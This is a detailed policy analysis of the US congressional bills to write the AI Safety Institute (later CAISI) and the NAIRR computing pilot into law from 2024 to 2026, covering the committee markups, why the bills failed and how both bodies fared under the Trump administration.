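The committee adopted Cruz's amendment on race and sex, which became section 304 of the bill. It would have required the president, through OSTP, to issue within seven days a directive forbidding federal agencies to promote any of 13 ideas in their AI policies. The first nine closely follow a list in President Trump's 2020 order on diversity training, and include the ideas that one race or sex is superior to another and that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist.

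The last four had more to do with AI. Agencies could not recommend designing AI systems to prevent "disparate impacts", meaning unequal effects on different groups, intended or not. They could not encourage developers to adjust their data for that purpose or to check for such effects before releasing a product. They also could not call for federal reviews of developers' data to ensure it matched an agency's view of bias or misinformation.

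The amendment restricted what agencies could say in their policies. IT Brew (2024) incorrectly reported that it would bar generative AI from promoting certain ideas about race. A bank could still have tested its lending software for racial bias, but NIST could not have advised it to. This restriction would have conflicted with NIST's existing risk framework, which treats harmful bias as one of the main problems to manage.

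Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the amendment destroyed Cantwell's bill and gutted Biden's executive order. He exaggerated the damage to the bill, since the institute and testbeds would have survived. His claim about the order is closer to the truth, because the ban covered every federal agency and much of the administration's AI policy aimed to prevent discrimination.

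Democrats had the votes to reject the amendment but let it through by voice vote. According to IT Brew, a committee spokesperson said Cantwell had accepted it so as not to give Cruz a platform or delay the markup. The spokesperson said she expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later. This got the bill out of committee quickly, but Democrats would have to negotiate the provision away before the bill could pass.

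Another new section would have required fellows, contractors and consultants who work for agencies without being federal employees to certify that they would not perform functions reserved for the government. Inspectors general would have audited who was paying them. This was probably Cruz's other successful amendment, since it matches his complaint about companies placing their people in government.

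### The votes

Cruz forced two roll calls and lost both 14 to 12, as the committee voted against banning environmental reviews of AI and against repealing Biden's executive order. Every Republican who voted sided with Cruz both times, including Young, Wicker and Blackburn, who were sponsoring the bill. The three sponsors wanted the institute but voted to repeal the order that had helped create it. DLA Piper reported that Cruz also failed to remove the institute from the bill and to stop the president from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress.

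The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. It also approved the CREATE AI Act, with amendments, by 19 votes to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The Democratic side had only 14 members, so at least five Republicans must have voted for it. The amended version still authorized no money for NAIRR.

### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) on September 9, 2024. His original cosponsors were two California Democrats, Lofgren and Ted Lieu, and Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee. The bill eventually had eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*.

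The bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. The center would have been allowed to test AI systems' capabilities, research how to measure their risks, advise federal agencies and work with allies on standards. It would have been required to support research on the risks of AI and study how AI systems could threaten the economy or national security. A consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups would have advised it. The bill did not include prizes or national laboratory testbeds.

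| Subject | Senate bill, as approved by committee | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline to set it up | 90 days | None, and only if money is available |
| Director | Not specified | Head of NIST or a designee |
| Special expert hires at NIST | Up to 30, until the end of 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Money authorized for the body | No sum | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
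| End date for the body | None | Six years after enactment |
| Companies' information | Confidential if the company says so | No agency may use it to regulate that company |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The House bill took "safety" out of the center's name but kept it in all four of its stated purposes, the reverse of what the Senate committee did. It was also more explicit about the center's limits, ruling out new enforcement or regulatory powers and making data sharing voluntary for companies. If a company did share information, no federal, state, local or tribal agency could use it to regulate that company. This might have encouraged companies to be open about flaws in their models, but it could also have prevented a regulator from acting after a company admitted to a serious problem.

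The Senate bill would have done more to make the institute permanent. It required NIST to create the institute and included no end date. The House center would have depended on Congress providing money and would have lost its legal basis after six years. However, the House bill did give the appropriations committees a funding figure.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University among the bill's endorsers.

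### The House markup

The House Science Committee took up the bill on September 11, two days after Obernolte introduced it. The committee approved nine AI bills in about an hour and a half, all by voice vote. Hendrix (2024) published a transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

The CREATE AI Act came first. Obernolte said the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train and next-generation models could cost over $1 billion each, which universities could not afford. The committee adopted a new version from Lofgren that gave NSF more flexibility and encouraged it to find partners outside the federal government. Her version also called for outreach to groups underrepresented in science, six weeks after the Senate committee had voted to restrict equity policies in AI. A further amendment by Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat,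 made technical corrections that OSTP had requested. Unlike the Senate version, the House bill authorized funding, according to DLA Piper (2024).

The committee made two changes to H.R. 9497. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, added labor organizations to the groups that would work with the center, noting that the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, already belonged to the institute's consortium. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, added privacy and confidentiality to the center's areas of work. Nobody offered an amendment on race or gender.

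The main disagreement was about money. Stevens said that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and Canada had pledged $50 million, but the bill authorized only $10 million. She had prepared an amendment to remove the figure. Lucas replied that $10 million matched what the institute had received for 2024, and that authorizing an unlimited amount would be a "blank check". He described the sum as $10 million a year, but the bill authorized it for only one year.

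Stevens withdrew her amendment to keep the bill moving. Lofgren agreed with her about the funding and also disliked the new name, which she thought would cause confusion in the United States and abroad. Lofgren still voted for the bill, and Lucas said he was willing to keep discussing the funding.

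## Why none of the bills passed in 2024

By mid-September 2024, committees in both chambers had approved bills for the AI safety institute and public AI computing, but none of the four bills had a date for a floor vote. The sponsors were counting on the lame-duck session. In August, the law firm Mintz wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that passage that year was unlikely because so little time was left, and guessed that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer meant to attach AI measures to must-pass legislation. Tony Samp, who headed AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, was more hopeful, telling Axios (2024) that November and December had "always been the window" for a compromise on AI.

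The annual defense authorization act was the obvious way to pass the bills, but neither chamber's draft included them. The House had passed its version in June. On September 20, Jack Reed and Roger Wicker, the top Democrat and Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, filed a package of 93 amendments to the Senate version. *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), the law firm Akin's list of the AI provisions in both drafts, includes neither the institute nor NAIRR. Sponsors would have to get the bills added while the two chambers negotiated a final text.

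### The autumn letters

Sixty-six companies and other organizations wrote to the Democratic and Republican leaders of both chambers on October 21, asking them to put the AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year (ITI and ARI 2024). The first two signatories were the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The others included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and several groups that campaign on the dangers of AI.

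The signatories argued mostly about competition. They warned that other countries, which were setting up their own institutes, would write the rules if the United States did not. They also said that a law would give NIST's work some certainty. They asked for "necessary resources", which neither bill offered much of, but did not ask for NAIRR.

More appeals followed the November election. MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen* describes a list, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, of twelve AI bills that Congress could still pass. The list included both institute bills but not the CREATE AI Act, possibly because the group had limited it to bills projected to cost less than $50 million. *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024), from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), argued for that bill. HAI's co-director, Fei-Fei Li, had served on the NAIRR task force.

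### From the election to the defense act

Republicans won the presidency and the Senate on November 5 and kept the House. A week later, Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year and reported that Republicans had little reason to make deals when they could wait for full control. It still listed the CREATE AI Act among the top contenders for inclusion in the defense act, and a House Republican leadership aide said negotiations over AI measures were continuing.

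Jay Obernolte, who had introduced the House institute bill, remained "highly confident" that at least part of it would pass, according to *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, an article on the Washington news site NOTUS. His Democratic cosponsor, Ted Lieu, saw "a reasonable shot." Mike Rounds cosponsored the Senate institute bill during the lame-duck session.

*Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reported on December 6 that the CREATE AI Act would probably be left out of the defense bill. The Armed Services committees released the bill's final text the next day. Axios (2024) reported that it did not authorize NAIRR and that an AI package Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had been working on "didn't materialize." The final text also left out the institute bills.

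In a Senate speech on December 10, printed in the Congressional Record, Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to look for a way to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. He thanked Rounds and Todd Young, who cosponsored both Senate bills, and blamed a "handful" of their colleagues.

President Biden signed the defense act on December 23, according to Mintz's *Report on AI Copyright Issues Delayed, Trump Builds AI Team* (2025).

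### What stopped them

The best-supported explanation for the institute bill's failure is opposition from Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios (2024) reported on December 12 that a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, were keeping several AI measures, such as the institute bill, out of must-pass legislation. It said Cruz saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. This fits Schumer's account, although Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party.

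Cruz was also in a good position to block a bill. According to Akin, the 93 amendments in the September package had support from both parties, the leadership and the committees responsible for each subject. If negotiators required the same support for later additions, Cruz's objection would have been enough to keep the institute out. This is an inference, as Axios did not name the other holdouts or say who blocked which bill.

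There is less evidence that an objection blocked the CREATE AI Act, the NAIRR bill. Cruz's public complaints were mainly about the institute and Biden's executive order, and at least five Republicans had voted for the bill in committee. He or another holdout may have objected to it as well, but it could also have failed over cost.

On November 21, while the defense negotiations were still going on, Cruz added a complaint about foreign influence. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that European governments were no longer content to regulate American technology in Europe and had "moved to regulate within the United States." His main example was an upcoming conference in San Francisco led by Britain's AI Safety Institute. He called the institute a regulator, although it had no regulatory power. He asked the Justice Department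 to investigate whether foreign organizations had broken the law by failing to register as foreign agents. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had cohosted the conference and lobbied US officials.

In his letter, Cruz also objected to the testing agreement that the US and British governments had signed in April. The Senate institute bill would have directed officials to build more such partnerships, which gave him a second reason to oppose it. But he was asking for an investigation, and there is no direct evidence that his complaint about foreign influence affected the defense negotiations.

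In June, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Fox News that Congress should not create "some new regulatory structure" or spend billions on what companies were already doing. A person who attended a meeting with him that month told Axios (2024) that House Republicans would not support bills that set up agencies or spent money on research and development. Taken literally, that would have ruled out the bills for both the institute and NAIRR.

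The leaders' position seems to have been softer in practice. Obernolte left the same meeting expecting to discuss a short list of "easy, basic bills" with Scalise. The Republican-led House Science Committee approved both bills in September, and its chair, Frank Lucas, stressed that they imposed no regulations. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House AI task force, expected the institute bill to struggle because Republicans disliked spending and anything that resembled regulation, but he was not describing the negotiations from inside.

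The final defense act also fits this explanation poorly. It authorized up to $500 million for regional technology hubs and more than $3 billion to replace Chinese telecommunications equipment. Republican leaders were evidently willing to put civilian technology programs in a defense bill, even ones that cost far more than the institute.

Republicans had pledged in their July platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas." The pledge did not mention the institute, but many people associated it with the order, and a Republican senator might well have hesitated to make a Biden-era body permanent weeks before a Republican president was due to cancel the order. No senator is on record giving this as a reason, though Cruz came close. The pledge also gave the institute's supporters a reason to hurry, since a statute would have survived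 the repeal. It does little to explain why the NAIRR bills failed, since NAIRR began with a plan that Congress ordered in 2020, before Biden took office.

Schumer's own schedule is the best evidence that the Senate was short of floor time. He was a sponsor of the institute bill and controlled the Senate floor, but Democrats' main aim after the election was to confirm Biden's judges. In the speech where he expressed regret over the loss of the AI bills, he also announced that he had started the cloture process for two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, did not formally send the CREATE AI Act to the full Senate until December 17, according to Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*. The committee had approved it four and a half months earlier.

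But a bill needs very little floor time if nobody objects to it. The Senate passed a bill on fake sexual images by unanimous consent that year, and in August it passed a bill that would have added federal judgeships the same way. Lack of time mattered because it left the sponsors with no practical way to pass their bills over the holdouts' objections.

In mid-December, House Republicans abandoned a 1,547-page bill that would have funded the government until March 14 and enacted many unrelated measures. President-elect Trump had complained that it was full of "giveaways" to Democrats, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Advocates had seen government funding legislation as another possible way to pass the AI bills, but there is no good evidence that this package included either the institute or NAIRR. By Schumer's account, the AI talks had failed before the package collapsed.

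Differences between the House and Senate bills would have taken time to settle, but they were probably not the main obstacle. The bills differed on the body's name and on whether it should expire, and only the Senate text contained Cruz's restrictions on race and sex in AI policy. The signatories of the October letter told leaders that the House and Senate "must come together on final legislation," and Young offered to change the name and edit the text to meet anyone's concerns. Axios reported that similar differences were holding up a bill on quantum research, but nobody named in the coverage blamed the failure of the institute bills on differences between the chambers.

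### The case against the institute

Cruz's most serious argument was that voluntary guidance would become mandatory. At the July markup, he said that Biden's order had given NIST the job of guiding federal agencies and private industry in developing standards "by which to regulate AI", MeriTalk reported. On this view, without Congress giving the institute any powers, another agency would write a NIST guideline into a rule or a contract, and companies would then have to follow it even though no legislator had voted on it.

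This was already happening to some extent. In May 2024, Colorado enacted an AI law that gave companies a possible legal defense if they followed NIST's voluntary risk framework.

Cruz also objected that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks. He feared that a permanent institute would keep producing advice based on contested political views, and that regulators would treat that advice as neutral science.

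The second argument was regulatory capture, which Cruz had alleged at the markup. The October letter could have strengthened that suspicion, because nearly every large American AI developer signed it. Companies that help design the official tests can steer them toward what they already do well, and smaller competitors would have to catch up if the tests later became compulsory.

Scalise's comment about the private sector points to a third argument, that the institute would duplicate existing work. Developers already tested their own models and employed the best-paid experts. A government center with $10 million a year would struggle to hire comparable people and might repeat the companies' tests with fewer staff.

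At the markup, Cruz offered an amendment to replace the whole institute bill with a ten-year moratorium on the rules in Biden's order, those in the White House's earlier AI Bill of Rights, and anything similar. The amendment would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. According to Axios, no other senator supported it.

### The sponsors' reply

Young denied that there was much to argue about. In June he said that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime." His spokesperson described the institute bill and the CREATE AI Act as "base hits" that authorized no new funds. Cantwell similarly said in July that the institute was already writing voluntary guidelines and that her bill would put this work into law.

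This answers the charge that the bill itself was a regulation, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about mission creep, which concerns what other agencies and the states might do with the guidance. The sponsors could have replied that NIST's framework predated the institute, so blocking the institute would not stop Colorado or anyone else from using the framework. Congress could also have limited how federal agencies used the institute's work, much as the House bill limited their use of information from companies.

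The supporters were more varied than Cruz's argument about regulatory capture suggested. The signatories of the October letter included Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and EleutherAI, a small nonprofit that releases its models openly. Neither had an obvious interest in protecting the largest developers. But broad support does not determine who would write the tests, and the letter did not address that question.

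Rounds gave the best answer on duplication when he told NOTUS that the government could not afford to have "every single agency or department trying to hire their own AI experts", and that a group at NIST could serve all of them. One reason not to rely entirely on companies' own tests is that a company has an incentive to go easy on a product it wants to sell. Scalise's "billions" fit the $32 billion a year that Schumer's working group wanted for civilian AI much better than the institute's cost.

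In December, Young said that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the policy. That was unfair to Cruz, whose objections were substantive, though partly overstated.

### Support without a leader

The institute bill had unusually powerful sponsors, including Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Another sponsor, Wicker, was the top Republican on the committee that negotiated the defense act and took part in the negotiations over its final text. In the House, Speaker Johnson was at least open to talks.

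Cosponsoring a bill takes a senator almost no effort, however, while forcing it past a determined colleague can take a great deal. Wicker would have had to fight Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, over a body with a budget of $10 million, when the defense act set policy for about $895 billion in spending. Schumer could have used floor time for an AI bill, but that would have left less time to confirm Biden's judges. Republicans were not going to confirm them in January, whereas an AI bill could be reintroduced. There is no record of either man explaining his choice this way, so this account is an inference from their incentives.

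The Republican sponsors also had little to lose by waiting, because their party would soon be in the majority. Young said in December that he would reintroduce the institute bill the next year. The delay mainly hurt the institute, which would face a new administration without a statute.

### The House task force report

The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Johnson had set up early in 2024, published its report on December 17, ten days after the release of the defense text. Obernolte and Lieu led the task force. Obernolte had told NOTUS that writing the institute into law was one of his main priorities.

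Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said the report recommended codifying NAIRR, according to the Augusta Free Press. Beyer was a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act and may have overstated the report's recommendation. Anna Eshoo, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, had told Axios the week before that the report mentioned it throughout.

The task force's report is less directly linked to the institute. MeriTalk described Obernolte's 2026 plan to codify CAISI as building on the task force's recommendations. That suggests the report supported government work on AI testing and standards, but does not show that the task force endorsed a permanent institute in 2024.

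Either way, the report came too late to help. All four bills expired on January 3, 2025. Eshoo retired from Congress that day, and Cruz replaced Cantwell as chair of the Commerce Committee.

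## How both bodies fared without a statute in 2025

Donald Trump, who had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, took office on January 20, 2025, seventeen days after the 2024 bills expired. He revoked the order that same day, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Neither the AI Safety Institute (AISI) nor the NAIRR pilot closed as a result.

### Why the revocation closed neither body

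Once a president revokes an executive order, agencies no longer have to follow it, but whatever they have already done under their own statutes stays in place until someone undoes it.

AISI depended little on the order because it operated under powers NIST already had, which the revocation did not affect. NAIRR was more exposed because Biden's order told NSF to launch the pilot. But NSF had done so a year earlier, and the 2020 AI act separately directs the agency to fund AI research and education, as a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) explains. NSF could therefore still run a pilot after the revocation, though it was no longer required to.

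*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, called the fate of many projects begun under Biden's order uncertain, even though his administration had reported meeting nearly all of the order's deadlines. On January 22, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed the institute among the Biden policies still in place, "at least for now". Trump also froze new regulations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, but neither body issued any. His own AI order of January 23 was a bigger threat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, it directed agencies to review the work they had done under Biden's order, which gave them an opportunity to drop programs.

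### The institute's first months under Trump

AISI had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on February 5, a year after taking the job, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The following week, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) reported that the institute's staff had not been invited to the summit.

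The institute then faced the threat of mass firings. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, was pushing agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are mostly new to their jobs and have fewer protections than other federal staff. Most of the institute's employees were probationary because the institute was new. On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". A day later, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for".

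The institute came close to losing most of its staff in 2025, but the planned cuts were scaled back. Axios (2025) reported that in early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and kept its technical staff. Congress had no say in either the plan or the retreat from it. A law might not have helped much, because the 2024 bills set no minimum number of employees. The administration could have fired nearly everyone while the institute continued to exist in law.

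A law would not have kept the top job filled either. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but reversed its decision before Burns had finished the hiring process. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Chris Fall got the job instead. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, became acting head.

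### From AISI to CAISI

In late May 2025, the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days after that report, on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

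Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because the institute's guidance was voluntary and had never limited anyone. Ted Cruz had similarly described the institute as a regulator in 2024.

The new mission had six points. The table compares them with the institute's stated aims and its work before the change.

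| Subject | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | AI safety and trust | US innovation and national security |
| Guidelines | Voluntary, mainly on safety | Voluntary, mainly on security |
| Risks to test for | Risks to public safety and national security | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Relations with companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
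| Public education | Help businesses and the public understand AI | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a stated priority | Test adversaries' systems for capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence, and track their adoption |
| Other governments | Work with their AI safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of AI standards |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |

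The center's everyday work changed less than its purpose. A scientist who in 2024 tested whether unreleased models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks could have continued that work under the new mission.

The biggest reversal was in international policy. AISI had built partnerships with foreign institutes, while CAISI was supposed to protect American companies from foreign governments' rules. Cruz had complained about European regulation in almost the same terms seven months earlier. But CAISI kept working with its British counterpart, which had dropped "safety" from its own name in February 2025.

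The center's leaders could cite the word "demonstrable" to turn down research on dangers that nobody has yet observed, where a testing body might be most useful. The mission statement does not define the word, so its effect depends on who is in charge.

The rebranding continued in May 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of companies and universities, The National (2026) reported. NIST said the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on different aspects of measuring and evaluating AI.

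### What the center kept doing

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the center had found security problems in both companies' systems. The British institute took part in the work, and the two companies described the fixes they had made as a result. That autumn, CAISI also did the kind of work its new mission had added, publishing a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's AI, with leading American models.

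By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with agreements to five. Developers often gave the center versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

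The center renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI plan. The language of the announcements also changed, from "safety research, testing and evaluation" in NIST's 2024 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* to "national security testing" in the 2026 title. The companies could have left the voluntary agreements when the government changed the terms, but they stayed.

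### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Although CAISI had nearly lost most of its staff in February, the plan mentions it in 17 recommendations, one of which appears twice (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The plan put CAISI in charge of working with developers to test the most advanced American models for national security risks. The center would also look for backdoors in adversaries' systems and check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. It would help federal agencies evaluate the AI they used, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

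The plan also called for CAISI to help write standards for highly secure data centers, share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, prepare incident response teams for failures of AI systems, and recruit leading researchers.

One recommendation comes closer to what most people mean by AI safety, though the administration avoided the word. The plan acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and called for a research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead it, with help from CAISI and NSF.

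The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI risk framework. Cruz had objected to NIST's advice on similar subjects in 2024. He got much of what he wanted without a law, because no statute protected the framework's contents either.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports some progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations. But the plan only recommends actions and provides no money, and a future president could discard it as easily as Trump discarded Biden's order.

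### The CREATE AI Act returns

On March 31, 2025, before it was clear whether the new administration would keep the NAIRR pilot, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Don Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House as H.R. 2385. The bill aimed to make NAIRR permanent within NSF so that it could keep supporting researchers despite the repeal of Biden's order, according to Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden*. In their published statements, Obernolte and Beyer talked about wider access to AI tools and competition with other countries, which was probably a better way to attract Republicans than defending something Biden had started.

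The sponsors also said that agencies and companies would donate the computing power, data and models, so NAIRR would not need "a massive new federal expenditure". The 2023 bill had already let NSF accept donated resources, and the Senate version never authorized any money, but the sponsors now presented donations as the main way to supply NAIRR. MeriTalk described this pitch as a new twist and linked it to DOGE's spending cuts.

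This made the bill easier to defend in 2025, but it also meant the bill would do less than the task force had planned, because it had wanted Congress to pay for the computing.

Obernolte said he was "really optimistic" that the bill would become law. In January 2026 it was still in committee.

### NAIRR after the change of president

The Action Plan also supported NAIRR, though more briefly. It recommended working with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the pilot. It suggested that NSF, NIST and the White House science office use the pilot to help develop a financial market for computing, so that universities and startups could buy what they needed without long contracts with the big cloud companies. It also called for a "lean and sustainable" capability to operate NAIRR.

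NSF acted on that last recommendation within six weeks. On September 2, 2025, it published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a call for proposals to run a NAIRR operations center. NSF planned to make one award of up to $35 million for up to five years. Proposals were due in February 2026, after the pilot's original end date.

The design largely followed the task force's, with an outside operator, an oversight office at NSF and a single website for users, who would also get a forum with an elected chair and board. NSF had set up much of the task force's structure without any law requiring it, while the bill that would have done so was still in committee.

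The task force had estimated that the operating organization alone would cost $310 million over its first five years, almost nine times the size of NSF's award. The award pays for coordination, and the computing has to come from other sources. NSF barred the operations center from using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers would use, conduct its own research, or hold competitions to choose suppliers.

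On September 1, 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won the full amount. It will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director had served on the NAIRR task force. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the two centers will gradually take over appropriate functions from the pilot. An official at the San Diego center described the project as aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Aligning with the current president's priorities is sensible for a program without a statute, but those priorities may change when the next presidential term begins in 2029.

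The award is for five years, but continued funding depends on NSF's priorities for NAIRR, the operator's performance and whether money is available. NSF will review the operator after two years and could renew the award for another five.

Meanwhile, the pilot kept growing. When NSF announced the call, the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with resources and had support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private and nonprofit partners. A year later, Bruch put the total at about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

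However, NSF counted over 25 private partners in September 2026, about as many as when the pilot opened. The count doesn't include how much each partner gave, so the pilot may have had more computing to share in 2026, or it may have divided a similar amount among twice as many people. Either way, the pilot remains far smaller than the task force's first phase.

### The turmoil at NSF

The pilot grew while NSF, which runs it, was cutting support for many of its researchers. Government Executive reported that NSF began canceling many grants in April 2025, after DOGE judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the canceled projects were about AI, including deepfake detection.

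There is no evidence that the cancellations took computing time away from the pilot, and its rising numbers suggest that demand held up. The harm to NAIRR was probably indirect, because a professor who gets free supercomputer time still needs a grant to pay the graduate students who will use it. The CREATE AI Act would not have protected those grants, because it covers only the shared resource, not NSF's other spending.

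NAIRR's stated goals had also changed. The task force's draft bill listed diversity among AI researchers as a purpose, but it is not among the four goals in NSF's 2025 call. The call's one goal about people is to expand the AI workforce and train the next generation. The new president may not be the only reason for the change, since the 2023 bill had already moved in that direction.

### Whether a statute would have made a difference

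MacKenzie responded positively to Lutnick's announcement of the new center. He wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name, which he attributed to support from both parties, industry and the public. Obernolte later made a similar point, saying that AISI and CAISI had "many of the same functions". On this reading, the bodies did not need a statute, because enough people wanted them to exist.

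Their record since then supports this up to a point. The center has more than twice as many company agreements as the institute had, and NAIRR has a five-year operator. But the new administration turned out to want both bodies, the center to study Chinese AI and protect American companies, and NAIRR to support research cheaply. Their survival in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what would happen under a president who wanted to close them. In February, when the administration seemed to have little use for the institute, its supporters could do little except complain.

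Carvao (2025) argued the opposite, that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. The priorities did change, but the September 2025 security work and the Action Plan's attention to AI control suggest that he overstated the shift. It matters more to the case for a statute that one cabinet secretary was able to rewrite a federal body's purpose in a press release.

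The 2024 bills would have stopped only part of that. Under the Senate bill, Lutnick would have needed a new law to change the institute's name. He would also have had to help build a coalition of friendly governments on AI standards, which fits badly with a mission to fight foreign regulation. But the Senate Commerce Committee had already removed "safety" from the institute's mission and duties in the bill, so he could have legally adopted most of the new testing program. The House bill, which kept safety in the center's purposes, would have protected safety work better, but only if Congress funded the center.

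At the January 2026 hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, called codifying CAISI an important part of the administration's AI agenda, MeriTalk reported. He also said the center should concentrate on standards. A statute written under this administration and with his support would be more likely to preserve the mission Lutnick gave the center than to bring back the earlier one.

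The lack of a statute has so far hurt NAIRR less than the safety institute, because nobody in the administration has tried to redirect NAIRR as sharply. Its main weakness is still its dependence on donations, which H.R. 2385 would not make compulsory.

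## What the 2026 bills would write into law

By the end of June 2026, Congress had two bills to codify CAISI and two to codify NAIRR. None would let the government force a company to submit a model for testing, and only one would authorize a specific sum. A law would mainly limit the freedom of the officials in charge. For CAISI, that is chiefly the commerce secretary, who rewrote the center's purpose with a press release in 2025, and for NAIRR it is the director of NSF.

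### The Senate bill for CAISI

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on February 26 with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. The same four senators introduced the 2024 bill, led by Cantwell. Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that the new version reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center.

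NIST would have 90 days to establish a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation", which is CAISI's 2025 name with "AI" spelled out. The center's mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

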